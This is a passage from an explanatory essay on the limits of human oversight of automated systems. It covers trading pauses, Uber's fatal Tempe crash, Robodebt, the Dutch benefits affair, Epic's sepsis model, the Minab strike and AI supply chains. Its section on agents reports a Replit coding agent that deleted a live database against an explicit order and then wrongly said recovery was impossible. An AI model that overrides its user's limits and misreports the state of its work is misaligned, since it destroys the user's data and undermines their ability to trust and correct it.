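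Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to read a screen, so the pause must have worked mainly by letting buy orders accumulate and giving other programs time to reset. We can't be sure from one episode that the pause caused the recovery, because the low price might have drawn buyers in anyway. But the timing fits, and so does the effect of the selling program, whose rule did great damage when the market had no buyers but little once it had them. The program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, continuing until 2:51 while prices were rising.

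Pauses did not help everywhere. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares had built their own safeguards, which paused their trading at different moments. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official about the investigation, compares the result to a stadium in which half the crowd stands and half sits, so nobody can see properly. Traders told investigators they could not tell whether prices were really falling so fast or their data was faulty. Some switched to manual trading and could follow only a few of their usual shares. With so many buyers gone, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000.

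So a pause protects a market when it applies to everyone in it, but can do harm when each firm pauses alone. Regulators drew this lesson within weeks and began a trial of automatic five-minute halts across all US exchanges for any covered share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level. This undid the most extreme results, but someone who had sold at a 50 per cent discount got nothing back. Understanding came long after the trading was finished, as Wiener had said it might. Berman reports that the SEC needed three months to gather and analyse the share-trading data, and even then mostly analysed them minute by minute.

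### Six seconds in Tempe

Nobody had been assigned to watch each action in either trading case, but a test car from Uber's self-driving division had a driver behind the wheel to watch the automated system and take over if it failed. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

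| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the classification to an unknown object, assumed to be still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
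| 2.6 | Changes the classification to a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; no room to steer around it; system holds back the brakes for one second and gives no alarm | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins a plan to slow gently | Looking at the road |
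| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over, at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system had detected Herzberg in good time. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. Uber knew that people did this, since it trained its drivers to expect it, and its cars had covered this route about 50,000 times.

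Several further design decisions left the driver as the last safeguard. Engineers had added the one-second delay so that the system's false alarms would not make the car brake violently. They had limited automatic braking to 0.71 g, although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. If braking within that limit could not prevent a crash, the system was designed not to brake hard, even to soften the impact.

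Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test with a moving dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

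Uber originally put two people in each car. In autumn 2017 it cut this to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the drivers but seldom checked the recordings.

A driver who relied on the system's alarm had only a fifth of a second to act, but one who watched the road had, by the NTSB's estimate, two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and could probably have prevented the crash. The driver looked down for about a third of the half-hour that the car was moving on public roads. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip.

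The NTSB named driver Rafaela Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, Polk (2019), the attorney for another Arizona county, reviewed the evidence and found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, in September 2020, as the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

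LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyers answered that she had been reading work messages while the programme played on another phone. They also argued that an accident was bound to happen eventually once Uber had left her alone in the car.

### Why people watch machines badly

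Some research supported the defence. The NTSB calls what happened automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a machine less well than they should because it usually works. It cites studies of air traffic control, aviation crashes and industrial monitoring, and concludes that humans are very poor at monitoring machines. People are less likely to detect failures that rarely happen, so better software can lengthen the time to notice in the formula even as it makes failures rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

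A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other information. It leads people to miss problems because the machine did not flag them, or to follow bad advice even when the evidence against it is in front of them. The second error can happen even when people have plenty of time. In the invented benefits office, an investigator who opens a file marked 74 out of 100 has all day to read it, but already has an idea from the score of what to look for.

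Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this kind of deference in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose among job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured one racial group. Participants chose equally qualified candidates from each group at the same rate when the advice was neutral or absent. When it was biased, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90 per cent of the time. The choices were hypothetical, and a professional recruiter with a reputation to protect might take more care. But participants were not rushed, so lack of time cannot fully explain their deference.

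In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argued that a human operator can take the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. She called this a moral crumple zone because the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Tempe fits this description only in part. Vasquez had real control, and the NTSB thinks an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so she was not merely a scapegoat. The division of consequences does fit. Uber's managers chose to have one driver instead of two and rarely looked at the recordings, although research had long shown that people lose attention when they monitor a system alone. Yet only Vasquez went to court. The Arizona State Law Journal asks whether anyone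 could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but the job instead required staying alert through dozens of uneventful trips, which is harder to expect of people than a quick reaction.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, extended the criticism to government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and found that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, such as spotting a wrong recommendation. The policies therefore make a poor algorithm look acceptable, because an official supposedly checks every decision, and they let agencies and vendors shift accountability to that official. Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the task and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice.

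Imperfect checking is better than none if the rest of the system stays the same. A caseworker who catches one wrongful suspension in five still spares many families. But if the office approves a worse model, or sets a lower threshold, because a caseworker will look at the results, the extra mistakes may outnumber the ones the caseworker catches. An advantage of Green's proposal is that the office would have to measure this.

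### Agents that act between glances

Language models now also work as agents, carrying out a series of actions, such as editing files or sending emails, without waiting for a new instruction each time. This puts ordinary users in a position somewhat like that of the driver in Tempe.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his public account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

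Lemkin was paying attention and had given an explicit order, but he learned of the deletion only after it had happened, and the first information he received about how to repair it was false. He depended on reports from the system that had failed, both to notice the problem and to decide what to do. The recovery succeeded because the agent had not destroyed a stored copy.

As users gain experience, they more often let an AI agent act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found this pattern among users of the company's coding agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new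 users.

Anthropic reads this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That change may well be sensible, since a person who approves a hundred actions an hour is probably not reading them. But an interruption shows only that the user wanted something different, not how many harmful actions went through unseen. Stepping in also requires the kind of sustained attention that failed in Tempe. The data come from the agent's maker and mainly concern programmers, who are better placed than most people to notice a bad command.

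Companies have not settled who should answer for an agent's serious mistakes. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders by researchers at the Wharton School. About a quarter would hold the employee who used the AI responsible, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Only around 10 per cent named the vendor. These answers are opinions rather than statements of law, but they suggest that many companies have not decided in advance who has the authority to switch an agent off. Such uncertainty delays the decision, as it did at Knight.

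### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This category includes many systems used in hiring and in decisions about public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

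The Act originally set these rules to start on 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products.

By Wiener's argument, Article 14 is right to require information as well as a stop button, and to require them from the provider, who is able to supply them. Its weakness, which Green identified, is that being aware of automation bias does not cure it. The article says that oversight must be effective but does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or a maximum time for catching them. A provider could meet the wording with a clear screen and a training course even if a caseworker still had to review forty files an hour.

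Article 14 also would not directly govern any of the accidents described here. Share-trading software is not on the Act's high-risk list, cars come under separate legislation, and the ability to delete a database does not by itself make a general coding agent high-risk.

### Limits set in advance

If people cannot react in time, designers can change the other factors in the formula. A cap on the rate reduces the number of actions per minute. Making actions reversible lowers the harm that each one does. A delay before an action takes effect gives people time to notice. A limit on the total works differently from all of these, because it replaces the reaction time altogether:

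harm before stopping ≤ limit + harm from actions already under way

The last term is easy to forget. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that the firm had sent but the exchanges had not yet completed. A fast system can have many such orders.

The benefits office receives about 110 claims a day. Suppose the software's designers let it suspend no more than 20 of them a day without an investigator's agreement. If a faulty update marked every claim as suspicious, 20 households a day would lose their payments instead of 110, and the office would know within hours that something was wrong. But the cap would not have helped the cleaner in the earlier example, whose payment stopped on a normal day as part of the normal error rate. Limits of this sort don't catch such steady mistakes, which may harm more people over a year than a sudden surge.

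Spending caps on agents have a similar gap. A cap of $50 a day limits what each user can lose, but a provider's faulty update that reaches 10,000 users with that cap could still cause losses of $500,000 in a day. The provider therefore needs its own limit on total spending across users.

Reversibility is attractive because it requires so little foresight. Lemkin recovered his database even though nobody had predicted that particular mistake. But reversibility also has drawbacks. In the Flash Crash, some firms said they withdrew from the market partly because exchanges might cancel trades, and a cancelled purchase could leave them with a sale they could no longer cover. Many things also cannot be undone. If the cleaner has already lost her flat, she will not get it back when the office pays her what it owes.

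A delay helps only if doing nothing is safer in the meantime. A two-day delay before benefits are suspended meets that condition, because families keep their money while it lasts. Uber's one-second delay before automatic braking had a reasonable purpose, to prevent unnecessary emergency stops, but the car kept moving at over 40 mph during that second. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the delay, kept Volvo's braking switched on, and lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. The lower speed gives both the software and the driver more time to react, and makes any collision less violent.

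Before the system runs, somebody has to set the limits on suspensions, dollars and seconds, and decide what the system should do while it waits. Wiener made a similar point in 1960, when he wrote that if a machine acts too quickly for people to interfere, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want. An automatic limit makes that requirement less strict, because it bounds the damage if the designers get the purpose slightly wrong. It also means that the designers, not the caseworker or the driver, decide how much damage is acceptable.

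## Why do some harms come to light only after years?

A steady error like the one that cost the cleaner her payment can last for years, because someone has to piece it together from individual cases. Detection delay is the time between the first harm and when someone who can change the system learns of it. The people affected usually wait longer than that for a fix, since an organisation can know about a fault and keep using the system.

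### Eight steps from harm to compensation

Eight steps lie between a wrong decision and any money the cleaner gets back, and each has its own obstacle:

1. The harm occurs. A bad rule or an outdated record may sit unused for years before it hurts anyone.
2. The person notices. The cleaner sees at once that her money is missing, but a job applicant who hears nothing may never learn that a program rejected her.
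3. She connects the harm to a system. The letter carries the office's name, and the caseworker cannot explain the score.
4. She complains, and someone believes her. If the office presumes that the score is right, she has to prove that it is wrong, perhaps with papers she no longer has.
5. Someone sees that the complaints form a pattern. Each victim knows of one case, and often nobody records how many suspended claims turned out to be correct.
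6. The organisation admits the fault, which may cost it money and its managers their careers.
7. It stops the system.
8. It compensates people, some of whom may by then have moved, died or run out of time to sue.

The number of cases falls quickly over the early steps. Suppose half of the 800 wrongly suspended households connect the suspension to the software, half of those complain, and half of those persuade an official. That leaves 100 cases a year, or about two a week across the whole office, which is few enough for officials to correct one at a time.

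The steps need not come in this order. In Australia, government lawyers identified the fault before it had harmed anyone.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded, often wrongly, that people repay welfare benefits under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. Catherine Holmes led a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, into the scheme. The overview of its findings, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a system centred on an arithmetic division rather than machine learning.

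Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's records often gave only a total for the year, so the scheme's designers decided to spread that total evenly across 26 fortnights. A student might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The yearly total of $26,000, divided by 26, comes to $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. The system would then treat the benefits for those 13 fortnights as wholly or partly overpaid and demand money back.

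Before Robodebt, officials had compared tax and benefit records for years. Staff reviewed only the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year, and asked employers for details before raising a debt. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. From September 2016 the Department of Human Services, which designed and ran the scheme, sent out 20,000 notices a week.

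It also reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to disprove the averaged figure for periods up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that it would apply averaging to most of the others by default. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

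LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, dates the first outline of the robodebt scheme to June 2014 and the legal advice against averaging income to that November. The advice went to a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes an email in which one of that department's officials called the proposal "flawed" because the law requires income to be assessed fortnightly. In February 2015 ministers received a paper that mentioned the need for new legislation, but the March submission to a cabinet committee stated that none was necessary and did not mention averaging.

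Two senior officials helped to keep the problem hidden, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It found that Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officers while the cabinet submission was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, partly because key admissions to its investigators cannot be used in a criminal trial.

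Within about three months of the full launch, newspapers and social media were full of reports of demonstrably wrong debts, and the national body for welfare charities had written to the minister to explain what averaging did. The department paused the online system in January 2017. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system followed the law. The department resumed it, and ministers cited the report against their critics for the next two years.

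Some people did complain and win. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department followed each ruling in that person's case but kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so later claimants could not learn from them. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice also concluded that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had it finalised. When a recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, rejected averaging that September, and on 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

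Distance does not easily explain this delay, because people who could have changed the design knew of the legal flaw before the first debt. By the strict definition, the detection delay for that flaw was therefore zero. If anything, scale shortened the wait for public exposure, because the scandal broke soon after the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Denial accounted for the next 35 months of the delay.

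Repayment has taken longer still. In 2020 the government promised to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts totalling $1.751 billion. A class action settlement added about $112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers later appealed against that settlement, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The savings package that contained Robodebt was supposed to bring in $1.7 billion, but AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

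### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch affair combined a harsh rule with a machine-learning model. The tax administration paid childcare benefit to parents in advance. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs, officials reclaimed the whole year's benefit, so a missing document could leave parents owing tens of thousands of euros. Officials based this all-or-nothing rule on their reading of a 2005 law and could apply it without software.

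From 2013 the administration chose which new applications to check by using a risk model, trained on past applications, to pick out those likely to contain errors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a member of staff then reviewed the highest-scoring applications without any explanation of the score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

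Officials also acted on their own suspicions. In 2014 they stopped payments to about 300 parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency in Eindhoven. The National Ombudsman examined 232 of these families and reported in August 2017 that the administration had treated them far too harshly and should compensate them. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the administration, had reached a similar conclusion in a memo that March. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020.

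Going to court did not help most Dutch parents, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Australian tribunals often believed claimants, but the department limited the effect of these rulings by applying each one only to the case at hand. Dutch parents lost more often, and each loss made the rule seem more legally sound.

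In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The report blamed ministers and officials, as well as the parliament that had passed a law with so little allowance for hardship and the courts that had upheld a strict reading of it. The government resigned in January 2021. At the time, officials estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Officials had selected these parents in several ways, so the total does not measure how much harm the model did.

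| Step | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Design decision | February–March 2015: minister, then cabinet committee, approve the scheme | All-or-nothing rule under a 2005 law; risk model from 2013 |
| Internal legal warning | November 2014 | March 2017 |
| Harm occurs | 2015, in the pilots | By 2014, in the Eindhoven case |
| People notice | When a demand or a debt collector reaches them | When payments stop |
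| They connect it to a system | December 2016, through press reports | July 2020, when the regulator rules on the risk model |
| Someone believes them | By mid-2018, in tribunal rulings | August 2017, in the Ombudsman's report |
| A pattern emerges | December 2016 to January 2017 | August 2017 |
| The government concedes | November 2019, in a court settlement | Late 2019, after an advisory committee's criticism |
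| The practice stops | 19 November 2019 | October 2019, when the court drops the rule |
| Compensation | Refunds promised May 2020; further payments in 2022; $475 million more approved June 2026 | €30,000 per affected parent promised December 2020 |

In both countries, the practice continued for more than two years after a pattern emerged. Better detection would have helped the Dutch parents in the years before 2017. From the start of 2017, Dutch and Australian officials had enough information but did not act on it.

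### A warning system that hospitals had not checked

People who received a Robodebt letter at least knew that something had happened to them, but a hospital patient has no way to notice that an alarm should have sounded and didn't.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for more than half of American hospitals, released a machine-learning model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes and can alert staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In its own tests, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

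About three years after the release, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported how the model had performed at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 per cent, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. Its AUROC was 0.63.

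Most of the alerts were false. Of the 6,971 stays the model flagged, 843 involved sepsis. That is about one in eight, the same figure as in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives a less favourable number from the study: if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would need to examine 15 patients to find one case.

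Of the 1,709 patients whose sepsis the model missed, 60 per cent still received antibiotics in time. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated promptly, so it added little. These figures do not show how many patients came to harm because someone relied on the model.

A later study at the same hospital suggests why doctors might not have noticed. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, analysed 77,582 stays and varied only the cutoff after which they ignored the model's scores. When they included every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. When they included only scores from before a patient met the definition of sepsis, it fell to 0.62. When they also excluded scores from after staff had ordered tests or treatment that suggested suspected sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than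 chance. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who prescribed them for suspected sepsis could raise the score. Doctors would then often have seen high scores for patients they were already treating, and a tool whose scores match its users' judgement tends to look reliable. False alarms were easier to notice, and Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, after nurses reported too many of them.

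Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Tech Policy Press), blames the hospital's records for the failure. According to Santoro, staff entered laboratory values and vital signs late, or in fields the model could not read, and a clinician with the same records would have been no better off. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the 2021 study, gave a different explanation in the University of Michigan article. Epic had used billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis, although hospitals bill inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Epic made these design decisions before any hospital in Michigan used the product. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but that the definition was of little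 clinical use.

The replacement model, which Epic released in 2022, provides a better test of the two explanations. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the original on the same patients at four American health systems. Across 227,091 hospital visits, the new version did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. If bad records had been the main cause, both versions should have performed poorly. The comparison isn't perfect, because each hospital had adjusted the new version to its own past records, which may have fitted it to local habits of data entry. Late data do matter to some extent. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis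 cases. But Santoro's account does not explain why the same records gave such different results depending on the cut-off time for counting scores.

The new version still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Performance also varies between hospitals. The score at which the model caught 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

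In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives the original model a pooled AUROC of 0.65, so the Michigan result was not an outlier, although results varied widely between hospitals.

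### An old record in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the local prosecutor's figure of 156 dead, including 73 boys and 47 girls who were pupils there, while Santoro gives 165.

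In this case, most of the delay came before the harm. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images suggest that a wall separated the site from the base by 2017, and one from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database used for targeting. The outdated listing caused no harm for years, until war planners needed a long list of targets quickly.

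AI's role in the strike is disputed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation told reporters that some personnel at Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System. Maven, Palantir's targeting and command software, combines more than 150 sources of data. The site was already mislabeled when it was entered into Maven, which listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks intelligence for reasons to rule out a target.

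Nobody has published evidence that a learned model mistook the school for a base. The false label came from an old record, which supports Santoro's argument that a person using the same database would have made the same mistake. That holds for a person who read only the label. Someone who looked at a recent image might have seen a playground, but Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to a few minutes. Still, the label had already gone uncorrected for years, when people had plenty of time to fix it.

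The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and the Central Command team went from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the site, and the officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school.

The United Nations has made the most definite official findings so far. Its fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, that this failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although some Pentagon staff knew within hours that its missiles had hit the school. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended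 to withhold their own findings until after the elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would do little to speed up the report's release, because the Pentagon could delay completing it, and officials have already described it as all but complete for months.

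### The cases nobody has found

All of these cases are known because someone eventually found them, so they are a poor guide to how long harms usually stay hidden. Suppose 100 systems each develop a fault this year, and each fault has a 10 per cent chance of being found in any given year. On average, the faults would take ten years to find. After five years, investigators would know of about 41 of them, which would have taken an average of 2.8 years to find. Investigators who relied on those 41 alone would greatly underestimate how long faults stay hidden.

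The known cases also differ in kind from the unknown ones. A written demand for money gives its recipient a reason to object and a court a document to examine. Robodebt's history is so detailed because a Royal Commission could force the government to produce more than 958,000 documents. A private company whose model lowers some applicants' scores without their knowledge may never face a similar inquiry.

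Discovering a harm can take a lot of luck, as the hiring records from pymetrics show. Some applicants failed at every employer they applied to between 2018 and 2022, but researchers published the pattern only in 2026, and only because the vendor had given them its combined records for a limited time. No applicant could have found the pattern by complaining, and incident reporting would have missed it too, because each rejection looked ordinary to the employer who made it.

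The known cases also cannot show whether harms caused by automated systems stay hidden longer than those caused by human officials. That comparison would require a count of clerks' undiscovered mistakes, which is missing too.

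## Who stands between the designers and the people affected?

Only the hospital stood between Epic and the patients whose sepsis its model missed. Many newer products involve more organisations. Suppose the benefits office buys an assistant that summarises claimants' letters for its caseworkers. Before that, a data firm paid people to mark thousands of sample summaries as good or bad, and a model provider used those marks to train a language model. A software company then wrote instructions for the model, built an interface for it and sold the product to the office.

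The cleaner writes that she earns well in December and almost nothing in January. The assistant gives the caseworker a monthly average, and her payment stops again.

### Who can see what, and who can change what

| Who | Decides | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which examples to collect and how to label them | Its own examples and the customer's instructions | The labels, before training |
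| Model provider | Objective, training data, tests, updates | Test results and, if contracts allow, the text that passes through its servers | The model, for every customer at once |
| Application builder | Which model to use, what to ask of it, what appears on screen | Its own logs and its customers' complaints | Instructions, checks and choice of model |
| Deployer | Whether to buy the product, and for which cases | Decisions, appeals and complaints in its own area | Settings, staffing, and whether to go on using the product |
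| Front-line staff | Whether to act on an output | The person and the file | One decision, if the rules allow it |
| User | What to enter and whether to rely on the answer | The answer, but seldom where it came from | Their own input |
| Affected person who is not a user | Whether to complain | What happened to them | Nothing in the system |

One person can hold two of these positions. The caseworker is both front-line staff and user, and someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine is both user and affected person. The cleaner is only an affected person. She never sees the summary, so she cannot point out its mistakes.

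The model provider could correct the averaging overnight for every customer, but it has no particular reason to know about it. The caseworker would spot the mistake when they opened the letter, but can correct only that one file. The office hears about bad outcomes and can stop using the assistant, but it would then lose the good summaries too.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an organisation cannot see. An organisation usually knows the firms it deals with, and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. In one of their examples, a company repackages Amazon's facial recognition as exam-monitoring software and sells it to universities. A student whom the software fails to recognise can complain to the university, and the university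 can complain to the company, but only Amazon can change the recognition model, and Amazon has no dealings with the student.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that assessing a system's risks requires knowing both how its makers built it and what their customers use it for, and that in many cases nobody knows both. They therefore doubt that risk assessment, on which much AI regulation relies, suits these chains. This conclusion goes too far, because two companies that each have half of the knowledge could share it, and the paper, which is conceptual, does not measure how often they fail to. Its explanation of why they might not share it is more convincing. A large provider depends very little on any one customer, so it can offer standard contracts and reserve the right to change or withdraw its service, while a small software company is in no position to demand to see the training data.

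Even full disclosure would leave some risks hidden. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a supplier may keep a known risk confidential or fail to notice a risk, or its product may become risky only when combined with someone else's. The cleaner's letter could be an example of the last. Perhaps the model tends to smooth uneven figures into averages, which does no harm in most summaries, and the software company reasonably asked for a single income figure per claimant. Neither company would find a fault by testing its own work. Someone has to test the finished assistant on letters like hers, and the office is the one that has them.

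Faults are also hard to remove once found. According to Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would make failures easy to isolate and correct. A carmaker can list the cars that have a bad batch of brake pads, but the software company cannot locate the part of a language model that averages incomes, and the provider cannot retrain the model without some risk to other customers' summaries.

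*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent map of these chains. It covers about 9,700 organisations, whose relationships a language model extracted from more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. The map shows that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft, which puts OpenAI at least two steps away from ByteDance's users. It also lists Scale AI, a data-labelling company, as preparing training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so its labelling habits could affect the models of four competitors. Models also reach users by more routes than before. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues wrote that customers could reach OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft's cloud, but the 2026 map also shows OpenAI's models on Google's cloud and in IBM's consulting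 platform.

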